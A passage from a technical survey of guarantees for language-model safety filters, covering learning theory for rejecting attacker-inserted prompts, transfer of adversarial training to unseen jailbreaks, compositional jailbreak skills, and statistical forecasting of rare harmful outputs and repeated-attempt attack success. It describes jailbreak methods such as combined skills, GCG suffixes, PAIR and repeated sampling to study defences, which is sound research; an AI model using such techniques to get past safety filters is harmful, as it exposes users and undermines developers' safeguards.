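There may be no filter that fits the labels in Rejectron's artificial dataset, and finding the filter with the fewest errors on such data is computationally intractable even for some very simple classes. In *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, Kalai and Kanade (2021) replace this step with an easier one. Their algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, separates the prompts that h allows from those that h blocks. Within each group, it trains classifiers that pick out batch prompts while flagging almost no training prompts, and rejects whatever they flag.

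The separation is necessary. Suppose every filter in the class gives opposite labels to opposite points, so it flags exactly one point in each opposite pair. If the training data consist of one such pair and the attacker adds another, no filter can flag both new points and neither old one. Once h has split each pair, a filter can flag the new point and accept the old one within each group. Kalai and Kanade prove that PQ learning is exactly as hard as this one-sided training problem, which is still hard. Even for rules that block a prompt when it has all of several features, an efficient PQ learner would solve a long-standing open problem in learning theory.

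Assumptions about the training data make the problem easier. In *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan (2024) assume that P is either standard Gaussian (bell-shaped) or uniform over strings of ±1, and place no limit on Q. Their algorithm repeatedly finds regions where nearly all the points must come from the attacker, and rejects them. For linear filters with p coordinates and a Gaussian P, the running time is about p^(log 1/ε) if some filter is perfect. If none is, the exponent grows like 1/ε⁴, which is about 10,000 for ε = 0.1. Embeddings of real prompts may follow neither distribution.

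Another way to save computation is to judge the batch as a whole. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) introduced a framework of the same name, in which the learner either rejects the entire batch or accepts it and outputs a filter. With high probability, the learner must accept if Q equals P, and any filter it outputs must have error at most ε on Q. One of the paper's tests compares the averages of products of up to k coordinates in the training data and the batch. If the averages match, a polynomial that fits the training labels well also has low error on the batch, because the squared difference between two polynomials is itself a polynomial.

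With this approach, a small number of attacks could make the filter reject everyone's prompts. Goel and colleagues note that the earlier tests could reject a batch after a tiny shift, and give versions that accept batches with shifts up to the order of ε. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extends testable learning from linear filters and decision trees to small neural networks. For networks with one standard hidden layer, the running time is polynomial under suitable assumptions about P. For general deeper networks, it grows exponentially with the number of neurons in the first layer.

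Judging the batch as a whole is no easier when P is arbitrary. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows how to turn any testable learner into a PQ learner. When a testable learner rejects a batch, it has detected some difference between P and Q. The conversion uses many of these weak signals to divide the inputs into regions. In some regions, the learner accepts and supplies a filter. The other regions contain almost only attacks, and the resulting filter rejects inputs there. The hardness results for PQ learning therefore also apply to testable learning.

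They also prove that linear filters are efficiently PQ learnable for any P and Q if the learner can, before it sees the batch, ask for the correct labels of points it chooses. For an embedding, however, most of those points would not correspond to any text, so nobody could label them.

### One prompt at a time

A chatbot has to respond to each prompt as it arrives and cannot wait for a batch. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies a filter that receives T prompts one at a time. Before each round, the attacker decides whether to insert a prompt or let an ordinary one through. The filter answers or abstains, then receives the correct label, but never finds out whether the attacker inserted the prompt. Every wrong answer counts against the filter, but an abstention counts only if the prompt was ordinary.

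In the earlier example of an unknown length limit, an attacker can force unlimited mistakes on a filter that always answers. With abstention, the filter can track the gap between the longest prompt known to be allowed and the shortest known to be blocked. For a prompt in the gap, it gives the label that, if correct, would leave the larger part of the gap. If the label is wrong, only the smaller part remains, so each mistake at least halves the share of ordinary traffic in the gap. Once that share is below 1/T, the filter abstains on everything in the gap. Over a million prompts, it makes at most 20 mistakes and abstains on one ordinary prompt on average, however many prompts the attacker inserts.

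For other classes, the method tracks the probability that the filters still consistent with the labels shatter k random ordinary prompts. Goel and colleagues treat one k at a time, and their total error is on the order of d²·log T. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) combines all values of k in a weighted sum that each mistake reduces by a constant factor. For any β > 0, the filter makes at most d·ln(1 + β)/ln(4/3) mistakes and abstains on at most 2T/β ordinary prompts on average. With d = 2 and β = T = 1,000,000, that is at most 96 mistakes and an average of at most two abstentions on ordinary prompts. Hiding among ordinary users does not help attackers, because the bound limits the number of mistakes rather than their share of the traffic.

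These results require the filter to know the distribution of ordinary prompts. Edelman and Goel (2026) prove in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* that without this knowledge, the total error can be at least on the order of √T, even when the VC dimension is 1. In their construction, a million prompts arrive in about 1,000 blocks. One block is ordinary traffic and the attacker writes the rest, but the filter cannot tell which is which, so abstaining has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning away an ordinary prompt. In each block, about one prompt in 1,000 has the unusual label, so answering has a similar chance of being wrong until the unusual prompt appears. Over a million prompts, this adds up to several hundred errors.

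Yu and Blanchard (*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, 2026) gave the first guarantee that covers every class of finite VC dimension and doesn't require knowing P, with errors growing roughly as T^(3/4). Blanchard and colleagues reduced the errors to the order of √(dT), the best possible. For a million prompts and d = 2, √(dT) is about 1,400, ignoring constants.

Both general results assume that the attacker writes all the inserted prompts in advance, as someone working through a published list of jailbreaks would. For attackers who adapt to the filter's answers, Blanchard and colleagues have guarantees only for classes with extra structure. Linear filters with p coordinates have this structure, but their limit contains a term of order p⁵. For 768 coordinates, that term is about 3 × 10^14, which exceeds any realistic number of prompts.

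The filter also needs correct labels while it runs. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) extends the model to labels with random errors, and Blanchard and colleagues cover the case where the filter learns the correct label only when it answers. Someone still has to judge every prompt that the filter allows or blocks.

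## From known attacks to unseen ones

The guarantees for abstention require either a batch of the attacker's prompts or correct labels that arrive while the filter runs. Before release, developers have neither, and they train the model to resist a collection of known attacks. Whether this training limits failures on unseen attacks depends on how those attacks are related to the known ones.

### How far an attack moves the features

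In *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) define two perturbation sets for each input x. The source set S(x) contains the attacks available in training. The target set T(x) contains everything the real attacker may use, including all of S(x). For example, S(x) might hold misspelled versions of a prompt, and T(x) might add versions recast as fiction.

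Their classifier has two parts. A feature extractor h turns the input into a vector, and a top layer turns the vector into scores. The variation of h over T is the greatest distance between the features of two members of T(x), averaged over random inputs x:

V(h, T) = E [ max over x₁, x₂ in T(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ ].

Let L_S and L_T be the average worst-case losses over the two sets. The theorem states that

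L_T − L_S ≤ ρ·σ·V(h, T),

where σ limits how fast the scores change with the features, and ρ limits how fast the loss changes with the scores. To prove it, take the most damaging member of T(x) and the most damaging member of S(x). Both lie in T(x), so the distance between their features is at most the maximum in the definition of V. Their losses can differ by at most ρσ times that distance, and averaging over x gives the theorem.

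Suppose a filter blocks harmful prompts with a score above 0. The loss is 1 for scores of 0 or less and falls steadily to 0 at a score of 1, so it is never smaller than the error. If the score is the only feature, ρ = σ = 1. With L_S = 0.02 and V(h, T) = 0.1, at most 12% of harmful prompts have a version in T that gets through. But if fictional versions move the score by 2 on average, the limit exceeds 200% and is useless. The error count would not work as a loss because it jumps from 0 to 1 at the boundary, however little the score moves.

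In text, one family of attacks seldom contains another. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) therefore drop the requirement that T include S in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*. They measure how far each attack can move the model's scores from their values on the unaltered input. They then bound the gap by a constant times the sum of these two distances, averaged over a sample, plus a term for sampling error. That term is about 0.014 for 10,000 inputs, losses between 0 and 1, and 95% confidence.

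Either theorem requires knowing how far the unseen attack moves the features or scores, which developers can't measure before they have seen the attack.

### The need for an expansion function

To avoid this problem, the 2022 paper uses an expansion function s, which converts source variation into a limit on target variation. The function must increase with v, satisfy s(v) ≥ v, and approach s(0) = 0 as v approaches 0. It must also satisfy

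V(h, T) ≤ s(V(h, S)) for every extractor h in the class.

The gap is then at most ρσ·s(V(h, S)). Developers can reduce this limit by training for low source variation, even if they don't know T.

Whether such a function exists depends on the sets and on the class of extractors. If S and T are the same, s(v) = v works. If h is linear and T is a ball with twice the radius of S, the features can move exactly twice as far, so s(v) = 2v works. If S(x) contains only x, source variation is zero however much the features vary over T, so in general no expansion function exists.

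The same failure can occur with text even when S is large. Suppose an extractor begins by correcting every spelling mistake. All the misspelled versions of a prompt then have the same features, so source variation is zero. Since s(0) = 0, the fictional versions would also have to leave the features unchanged, but correcting spelling does not ensure this. An expansion function can exist only if no extractor in the class ignores the known attacks while reacting to the unknown ones. A class of large neural networks very probably contains such an extractor because these networks are so flexible.

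The evidence so far comes from images. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal measured source and target variation on 315 saved versions of image classifiers. For each source set, target variation was at most a fairly small constant multiple of source variation. In one case, penalising source variation in training raised accuracy against the worst of all the tested attacks from 2.48% to 12.59%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 82.83% to 72.91%. The researchers caution that the bounds can be loose and that it is unclear whether neural networks have an expansion function at all.

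For text, researchers could train many filters and measure how far the features move under known rewrites and under several held-out families of rewrites. They would then fit a curve through zero and test it on new filters and new families. They would have to leave out rewrites that change the correct answer, because a good filter's features should move for those. The hardest test would use filters trained to ignore only the known rewrites. If a held-out family moved the features of even one such filter a long way, that would refute the proposed curve.

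Even a curve that passed these tests would not be a proof. A search finds a large movement but not necessarily the largest, so the measured target variation is probably too low. The next family of attacks may also differ from those used to fit the curve.

The 2025 paper sets a more modest goal that does not require predicting attacks. After a new attack appears, the defence may have a higher loss for a fixed grace period, but must then bring the loss back down while still resisting old attacks. The bound suggests a training penalty for this purpose but does not prove that training will meet the deadline. Even if it does, users remain exposed during the grace period.

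### A dictionary of jailbreak skills

*Adversarial Déjà Vu* (Dabas, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) proposes that new jailbreaks largely recombine skills from earlier attacks, where a skill is a reusable tactic such as presenting a request as academic work. If so, known attacks should be informative about unknown ones.

An automated pipeline extracted the skills from harmful requests paired with their jailbreak versions. According to the project page for *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, the pipeline found 16,901 skills in 32 papers from November 2022 to November 2024. The researchers built the dictionary from attacks dated before 15 August 2024 and tested it on later ones.

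Sparse dictionary learning looks for a small set of vectors that can be combined to approximate a much larger set. If v is the vector for one skill and the columns of D are the dictionary entries, the standard method chooses D and a list of weights a for each skill to minimise the total of

‖v − Da‖² + λ·Σ|aᵢ|.

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second favours weights that are mostly zero. The resulting dictionary had about 397 entries, each with a name and description written by a language model. Testing it on a later skill means keeping D fixed and looking for a few entries that reconstruct the skill. On average, five to seven were enough. As the dictionary covered more attacks, a score for how well it explained unseen skills rose and then levelled off at about 4.3 to 4.4.

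The plateau suggests that later papers contained few new tactics, but it is weaker evidence about attackers in general, because researchers who publish within two years of each other read the same work. The pipeline may also have described old and new attacks in similar terms, which would make them look more alike than they are. Reconstructing ordinary persuasion techniques would be a useful control. If the dictionary did equally well on those, its success with later jailbreaks would mean much less.

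Dabas and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B and Zephyr 7B on harmful requests rewritten with combinations of skills. This substantially reduced harmful responses to unseen attacks, including those spread over several turns, while refusals of harmless prompts remained low. One of their models outperformed OpenAI's o4-mini on most attack families. Covering more skills helped in a way that adding data alone did not, and training on larger combinations helped against more complex attacks.

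These are good results for a training method, but they don't amount to a guarantee about combinations. If we round the dictionary to 400 entries, it allows

400 × 399 × 398 / 6 = 10,586,800

combinations of three, and about 83 billion combinations of five. Suppose a model refuses every harmful request unless three particular skills occur together. Testing all 400 skills separately and all 79,800 pairs would reveal no failures. A test of 10,000 random combinations of three would include the dangerous one only about 0.1% of the time. Even a test that put the success rate below 1% would leave room for more than 100,000 successful combinations. Each combination can also be worded in countless ways.

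The reconstructions show that the vector for a new skill lies near a weighted sum of the vectors for old skills, but they do not show that a model that resists the old skills will also resist the new one.

### Combinations and transfer in 2026

Combined attacks sometimes defeat a model that mostly resists each attack alone. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, 2026) tested gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on seven categories of harm. One technique alone succeeded in one category, while pairs of techniques succeeded in two, three or five. All three techniques together succeeded in five, no more than the best pair. With one model and ten prompts per category, the study is too small to show how large the effect usually is.

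In a broader comparison, *Compositional Jailbreaking* (Bugnot, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applied all 132 ordered pairs of 12 simple transformations to 520 harmful requests and tested the results on three older models. Most pairs succeeded no more often than the stronger of their two transformations alone, often because one interfered with the other. A small share succeeded more often than either transformation alone, but these pairs differed between models. A defender therefore can't identify the dangerous pairs from the success rates of individual transformations, or assume that the same pairs will be dangerous for another model.

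A model's resistance also varies a lot between types of attack. *aiXamine* (2026), a comparison of many models, found an average gap of 47 percentage points between a model's best and worst jailbreak categories.

Other experiments show considerable transfer. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence that rejected 96.44% of attacks on average after training on plain harmful requests alone, compared with 96.58% after training on three families of attack. However, if the 96.44% average covered ten types of attack equally, the defence could have rejected every attack of nine types and only 64% of the tenth.

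In the largest test, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to write prompt injections and used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. The training used the weaker half of the attacks. The stronger half was held out for testing, along with several datasets and all of agentic coding. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in every held-out test, and 89% in its best. No model could score 100% on some of these tests, because they contain ambiguous cases and labelling errors.

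In a separate exercise, GPT-Red attacked the finished model directly and succeeded less than 4% of the time. Broad training protects against more than the exact attacks it includes. But an attacker can try many times, and one who uses different methods from GPT-Red might succeed more often.

### Training on short attacks

There are also theorems about a narrower kind of transfer, in which the unseen attack is a longer version of the training attack. Developers would like to train on short adversarial suffixes because searching for long ones takes a lot of compute.

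Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, study a one-layer transformer without the usual nonlinear step. Its prompt contains N worked examples of a linear rule, followed by a question with a numerical answer. The attacker appends M more examples and may shift each one by a limited distance. If training uses M_train such examples and the real attack uses M_test, the average worst-case squared error is at most on the order of

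d + d²/N + N²·M_test²/M_train⁴,

where d is the number of coordinates in each example. The last term stays the same if M_train grows with the square root of M_test. A model trained with 40 attack examples therefore has the same bound against 400 as a model trained with 20 has against 100.

The bound describes how the error may grow, but does not show that the error is small. The full theorem contains the term 2·Tr(Λ), where Tr(Λ) is the sum of the variances of the input coordinates. A model that ignores its prompt and always answers zero has an average loss of only ½·Tr(Λ) under any attack, so the bound is at least four times that loss. The proof also assumes normally distributed inputs, particular starting weights and unlimited training on an upper bound of the real loss.

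The researchers then trained five language models on GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens and attacked them with suffixes of up to 120 tokens. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced the success rate of attacks by at least 30% in every experiment. When the attacker also used GCG, the correlation between the success rate and the ratio √M_test/M_train was above 0.7 for each model. For other suffix attacks, the correlation was often weaker or absent, in some cases because almost all of the attacks failed.

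The length rule did not hold for PAIR, which rewrites the whole request in fluent language. Training Vicuna on 20-token gibberish suffixes cut PAIR's success rate from 84% to 42%, but training on 50-token suffixes cut it only to 55%.

### Training on shifted embeddings

Continuous adversarial training shifts the embeddings of a prompt's tokens in whatever direction makes the model behave worst, and trains the model to refuse anyway. This removes the need to search for text, but the shifted vectors usually don't correspond to any real text, so it is not obvious why the training should protect against attacks that people can type.

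Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, add an embedding matrix W to the same simplified transformer. Training shifts embeddings by up to ε, while the real attacker shifts M of the N original inputs by up to r. The error is at most on the order of

(1 + M·r²/N²) · Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) + 1,

where the σᵢ are the singular values of W, the factors by which it stretches inputs in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest of them. Fu and Wang conclude that a larger ε in training gives more protection against real inputs.

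This holds if W stays fixed, but training also sets W. If the stretching factors grow in proportion to ε, the fraction does not shrink. If W does stay fixed, their formula for the trained model's answer tends to zero as ε grows, so the model becomes robust by ignoring its prompt.

Something similar may happen in real models. Fu and Wang trained six of them and measured both attack success and the share of answers that a judge preferred to those of an older reference model. For Mistral 7B, the PAIR attack's success rate fell from 56% to 12.2%, but the preferred share fell from 90.96% to 15.76%. Qwen2.5 7B's preferred share fell much less, from 91.14% to 77.07%, while PAIR's success rate fell from 46.2% to 15.2%. A penalty that makes the stretching factors more equal raised Mistral's preferred share to 29.09% but lowered Llama 3.1 8B's from 45.71% to 29.74%.

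Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, found an attack to which this protection does not transfer. After Llama 3 8B underwent continuous training, GCG succeeded on 4% of harmful requests and PAIR on 13%. An attack in which a second language model writes prompts to fit a given harmful answer succeeded on 88%.

Hu and colleagues therefore combine continuous training with prompts generated in this way. They prove that the average losses on real and generated prompts differ by at most 2Mε, where M is the largest possible loss and ε is the average total variation distance between the distributions of real and generated prompts for the same answer. If M = 1 and ε = 0.05, the difference is at most 0.1. But nobody knows the distribution of real prompts well enough to measure ε, and an attacker can concentrate on prompts the generator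 misses.

The combined method reduced the new attack's success rate from 88% to 32%. This is limited evidence of transfer, because the attack's prompts are generated in the same way as the training data. Training on generated prompts without the embedding shifts reduced the new attack's success rate to 23%. However, an attack that makes random surface changes then succeeded on 88% of requests, compared with none after continuous training. Each method mainly protected against its own kind of attack. With both, at least one of the tested attacks still succeeded on 36% of requests.

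### What a guarantee about combinations would need

A guarantee that extended from known skills to all their combinations would first need a set of precisely defined skills. A name such as "recast as fiction" is not enough, because it covers countless different texts. The definition would have to determine, for any two texts, whether one results from applying the skill to the other. The guarantee would then need rules for how many skills an attacker may apply, in what order, and whether the same skill may be used twice.

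The proof would also need a bound on how errors grow as skills are combined. Suppose every plain harmful request scores at least 0.45, and a filter blocks any request that scores above 0. If each skill lowers the score by at most 0.1, whichever skills came before it, a request that uses four skills still scores at least 0.05. The filter therefore blocks every combination of four skills. There are more than a billion such combinations, but the proof needs only one limit for each of the 400 skills.

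The condition "whichever skills came before it" is the difficult one, because tests on plain requests measure only the effect of the first skill, and Bugnot and colleagues' results show that a transformation's effect can depend on what it is combined with. Even regular growth in the success probability can be too fast. If a plain request succeeds with probability 0.1% and each skill multiplies the odds by ten, one skill raises the probability to about 1%, two to 9% and three to 50%.

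Finally, every combination must have the same correct answer as the original request. Two skills can each meet this condition alone but fail it when combined. For example, a crime novel or a one-sentence answer can contain usable burglary instructions, but a one-sentence crime story probably can't.

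## Estimating rare failures from sampled prompts

Unlike a proof about combinations of attacks, sampling does not need an exact definition of each attack. Developers choose a source of prompts, draw some at random, count the failures and calculate how often the system could fail on other prompts from the same source. The guarantee covers any kind of semantic attack that the source produces, but it bounds only the average failure rate, not the damage from the worst prompt.

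### What a clean test shows

As with average error, if n independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is at most about 3/n with 95% confidence. Ten thousand trials without a failure are therefore still consistent with a failure rate of 0.0003, or 300 failures per million uses.

The Clopper–Pearson bound extends this to tests with some failures. After k failures in n trials, the upper limit is the failure rate at which the chance of seeing k or fewer failures is 5%. In 10,000 trials, one failure raises the limit from 3 to 4.7 per 10,000, and five failures raise it to 10.5. A two-sided interval also gives a lower limit and splits the 5% between the two, so its upper limit after a test with no failures is about 3.7/n. *Lumos* (2025) describes using such intervals to certify whole language-model systems, for example to show that responses are safe with probability at least 0.99 over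 a stated distribution of prompts.

The bound needs a correction when developers use the same trials to choose between systems. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) applies one to judges, which are language models that follow written instructions on what to allow or block. If developers try N versions of the instructions, they divide the 5% by N and compute every limit at that stricter level. With 20 versions, the limit after a test with no failures only doubles, from 3/n to 6/n.

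This method is impractical for very rare failures. Showing that a failure has a probability below one in a billion would take three billion trials without a failure, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) calls plain sampling computationally infeasible for probabilities between 10^−5 and 10^−9.

Like any bound on average error, a test that finds no failures provides no evidence about an attacker who draws prompts from a different distribution. Other kinds of guarantee don't depend on a distribution. For example, *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025) gives limits on particular outputs that hold for every prompt.

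### Forecasting from the most dangerous prompts

A test that records only success or failure can't distinguish between two prompts that both draw refusals, even if one has an elicitation probability of 10^−12 and the other 10^−3. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measures these probabilities on a small set of prompts and uses the highest ones to forecast failures in a much larger deployment.

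Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. A deployment of n prompts will typically contain about one prompt at that level, so Q(n) serves as a forecast of the highest elicitation probability among them. The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which increases with p. If S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, the method assumes that for high scores

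ln S(ψ) = aψ + b.

The method fits this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it. This is justified by extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in large samples. For many underlying distributions, the distribution of a large sample's maximum approaches one of three standard shapes. If that shape is the Gumbel distribution, the tail follows a straight line. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel rather than derive it, but the assumption is plausible, and they support it with an analogy to the smooth improvement of language models during training.

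Suppose a test of 1,000 prompts puts the one-in-100 level at p = e^−20, about two in a billion, and the one-in-1,000 level at e^−10, about 0.005%. The exponent halved with a tenfold increase in prompts, and a straight-line extrapolation assumes it will halve again with each further tenfold increase. This gives a forecast of e^−5, or 0.7%, for the worst of 10,000 prompts, and e^−2.5, or 8%, for the worst of 100,000. The forecast for deployment is concerning even though the test would probably have shown no failures.

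Risk can also be high when no single prompt is likely to elicit the behaviour. If each of 300,000 prompts has an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, there is a 95% chance that at least one response will show the behaviour. Jones and colleagues forecast this aggregate risk by drawing elicitation probabilities from the measured distribution and its extended tail.

### How accurate the forecasts were

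In the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological questions. Jones and colleagues tested 100 to 1,000 prompts on two Claude models and their base versions, then used the results to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

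The forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average (1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale). Since 72% were off by less than a factor of ten, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. A developer who relied on a single forecast could therefore be badly misled.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact sentence, because it can be calculated directly from the model's token probabilities. A model can convey the same information in many other words, so the true risk is higher. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and checked them for a key term. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half.

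When harmful answers are rare, estimating their probability by sampling whole answers takes many samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reduces this number with importance sampling. The method alters a model's internal activations to make harmful answers common, samples from the altered model and weights each harmful answer by the ratio of its probabilities under the original and altered models. For example, if an answer has probability 0.0001 under the original model and 0.1 under the altered one, each occurrence counts as 0.001. The answer appears about 50 times in 500 samples from the altered model, so the estimate is about 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 0.0001, which is correct. With 500 samples from the original model, it would most likely not have appeared at all. In the paper's experiments, the method needed 10 to 20 times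 fewer samples than plain sampling.

They also sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests that contained no jailbreak. Llama 3.1 8B gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests, compared with 1.6% when they took a single answer built from the most likely token at each step. Part of this increase may come from errors by the judge that labelled the answers. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests even if every answer were harmless.

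The most important finding for semantic attacks is that harmless rewording of a request can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A low estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence that the probability is low for another.

### When the straight line fails

Jones and colleagues assume test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and they do not study shifts between them. They acknowledge that real adversaries may adjust their prompts to the model. Their deployments were also at most 1,000 times larger than their tests, so forecasts for billions of prompts remain unchecked.

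Forecasts can fail even when the distribution stays the same. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) point out in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that the test must be large enough to contain the kinds of prompt that will cause the worst failures. If one prompt in 10,000 is a crime-novel attack, a test of 1,000 prompts has about a 10% chance of including one, while a deployment of a million will include about 100. If the test includes none, its ten highest scores come from other kinds of prompt, and extending the line through them gives no information about crime-novel attacks.

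To see how much this matters in practice, they used real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested, which had 270 million to 32 billion parameters. Jones and colleagues' forecasts were more often too high. Schwarzer and Niekum's analysis suggests this is because the highest score in a small test is, on average, rarer than the fitting method assumes, which raises the forecast. Prompts that a single model writes from one set of instructions are also probably more alike than prompts from thousands of users, and so less likely to include a rare dangerous kind.

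Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large mock deployment, and train the model so that the line fitted to the test set predicts the worst scores in the deployment. In a game where a model must keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold and lowered the worst-case risk about as much as training against that risk directly did. But the training set must contain the rare kind of prompt, so the method cannot prepare a model for an attack that nobody has collected.

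### Success after many attempts

An attacker can also repeat an attack. Let P be the probability that one response to a given request is safe. The probability that k independent attempts all fail is P^k, so the expected share of requests for which every attempt fails is the average of P^k over all requests. For a single request, P^k falls exponentially as k grows, but the average over easy and hard requests can fall much more slowly. If P is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, the average is 1/(k + 1), or about 1% after 100 attempts. If P is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 0.9, the average is 0.9^k/(k + 1), or less than one in a million after 100 attempts.

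Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, prove a general version of this. For large k, the surviving share is approximately

C · e^(−μk) · k^(−ν),

where e^(−μ) is the highest value that P can approach, ν is larger when fewer requests come close to that value, and C is a constant. If some requests are almost perfectly safe, μ is 0 and the surviving share follows a power law, which means that each tenfold increase in attempts divides it by the same factor. If even the safest request has some minimum chance of a harmful response, μ is positive and the exponential term eventually dominates. In experiments on models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, the share followed a power law when there was no attack and fell roughly exponentially under strong attacks. Halder and colleagues interpret this as a change of regime caused by the attack.

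Biroli (2026) disputes both laws in *Escaping Alignment*. In his trap model, named after a theory of how particles escape energy wells in glass, each request has a barrier E, and each attempt succeeds with probability e^(−E). The barriers follow a bell curve across requests. After N attempts, the requests that have not yet succeeded mostly have barriers above ln N. The tail of a bell curve thins out faster and faster, so each tenfold increase in attempts succeeds on a larger fraction of the remaining requests than the last.

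The table illustrates the difference using the mean barrier of 4.4 and spread of 1.76 that Biroli fitted to Qwen2.5 7B. As a rough approximation, a request survives if its barrier exceeds ln N. The last column extrapolates a fixed power law from the first two rows.

| Attempts per request | Surviving, trap model (%) | Surviving, fixed power law (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 45 | 45 |
| 1,000 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
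| 10,000 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| 100,000 | 0.003 | 0.2 |

A developer who fitted a power law to the first 1,000 attempts would overestimate the share of requests that survive 100,000 attempts about 80-fold.

In Biroli's measurements, the exponent of the supposed power law rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at a few hundred, with no sign of levelling off. He fitted the trap model to data from up to 100 attempts per request and used it to predict the share of requests that would survive up to 10,000 attempts. Across two Qwen models and three sets of labels, the predicted share was off by a factor of 1.05 to 1.23 on average, compared with 1.4 to 20 for a power law.

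Biroli attributes the exponential fall to the size of the dataset. He used 400 harmful requests, so 0.3% is about one request. Once only the hardest request survives, the average depends on that request alone, and the survival of a single request always falls exponentially. If this explanation is right, the exponential phase should start later in larger datasets, whereas a real limit on P would make it start at the same point regardless of dataset size. When Biroli drew random subsets of his requests, the exponential phase did start later in the larger ones.

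This is good evidence about his own data, but it doesn't refute Halder and colleagues' theorem, which holds for any distribution with the assumed upper limit. The dispute is about whether real requests have such a limit, and an exponential curve from a few hundred requests cannot settle that. The two studies also used different attacks, and a strong enough attack may well leave no request almost perfectly safe. Repeating the subset test on Halder and colleagues' data would help answer the question.

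The choice of law matters most to a developer who can run 100 attempts per request and wants to predict the results of 100,000. Extending a power law overstates the model's resistance if the exponent is still rising. An extended exponential suggests that the model will soon fail on every request, although requests outside the dataset may be much harder to attack than any in it. Both studies also assume that attempts are independent and drawn in the same way, and Biroli explicitly excludes attacks that learn from earlier failures.

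The absolute numbers are less reliable than the shapes of the curves. One automated judge flagged 4.4% of the answers as unsafe, while another flagged 0.3% of the same answers. When people checked 500 answers from one model, they agreed with 14% of the first judge's flags and 79% of the second's.

### Guaranteed lower bounds for one prompt

Forecasts and fitted curves can be too high or too low. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) proves a narrower result, a lower bound on the probability that a given model responds harmfully to one given prompt. Clopper–Pearson intervals seldom give a useful bound here, because their lower limit is zero until a harmful response appears.

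The method treats all possible responses as a tree. Each branch adds one token, and the probability of a partial response is the product of the token probabilities along its path. A program called the safety oracle labels partial responses as harmful or harmless. The method assumes that a harmful partial response stays harmful whatever follows, so the search can stop there and count the whole probability of that branch. The harmful branches don't overlap, so the sum of their probabilities is a lower bound on the true probability of harm. This bound holds with certainty, not just with 95% confidence, whichever branches the search explores, though a poor choice of branches would make it weaker. Nazeri and colleagues guide the search with a direction in the model's internal activations that is associated with harmful answers.

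For the question "What are the best ways to rob a bank?", a search that generated 1,000 tokens showed that Llama 3.2 3B responds harmfully with probability at least 1.34 × 10^−6 at one randomness setting. An attacker who sent this question a million times would therefore have at least a 74% chance of getting a harmful response. Ordinary sampling with the same number of tokens produced no harmful answers and gave an upper limit of 10% on the probability, so the true value could lie anywhere between about one in 750,000 and one in ten.

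A lower bound on a model's failure probability can show that the model is unsafe but never that it is safe. It does, however, hold for any attacker. The worst prompt is at least as bad as any prompt examined, so a lower bound for one prompt is also a lower bound for the worst. An upper bound for one prompt may not hold for the worst prompt.

The certainty applies only to what the oracle labels as harmful. In an experiment about breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi, the oracle flagged any answer that named one of three programs. One flagged answer warned that hacking is illegal and named Scapy, a common networking library. The bound correctly describes the appearance of those names, but people may disagree about whether it also describes harm. Nazeri and colleagues leave distributions of prompts to future work.

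### PAC-Bayes bounds for judges

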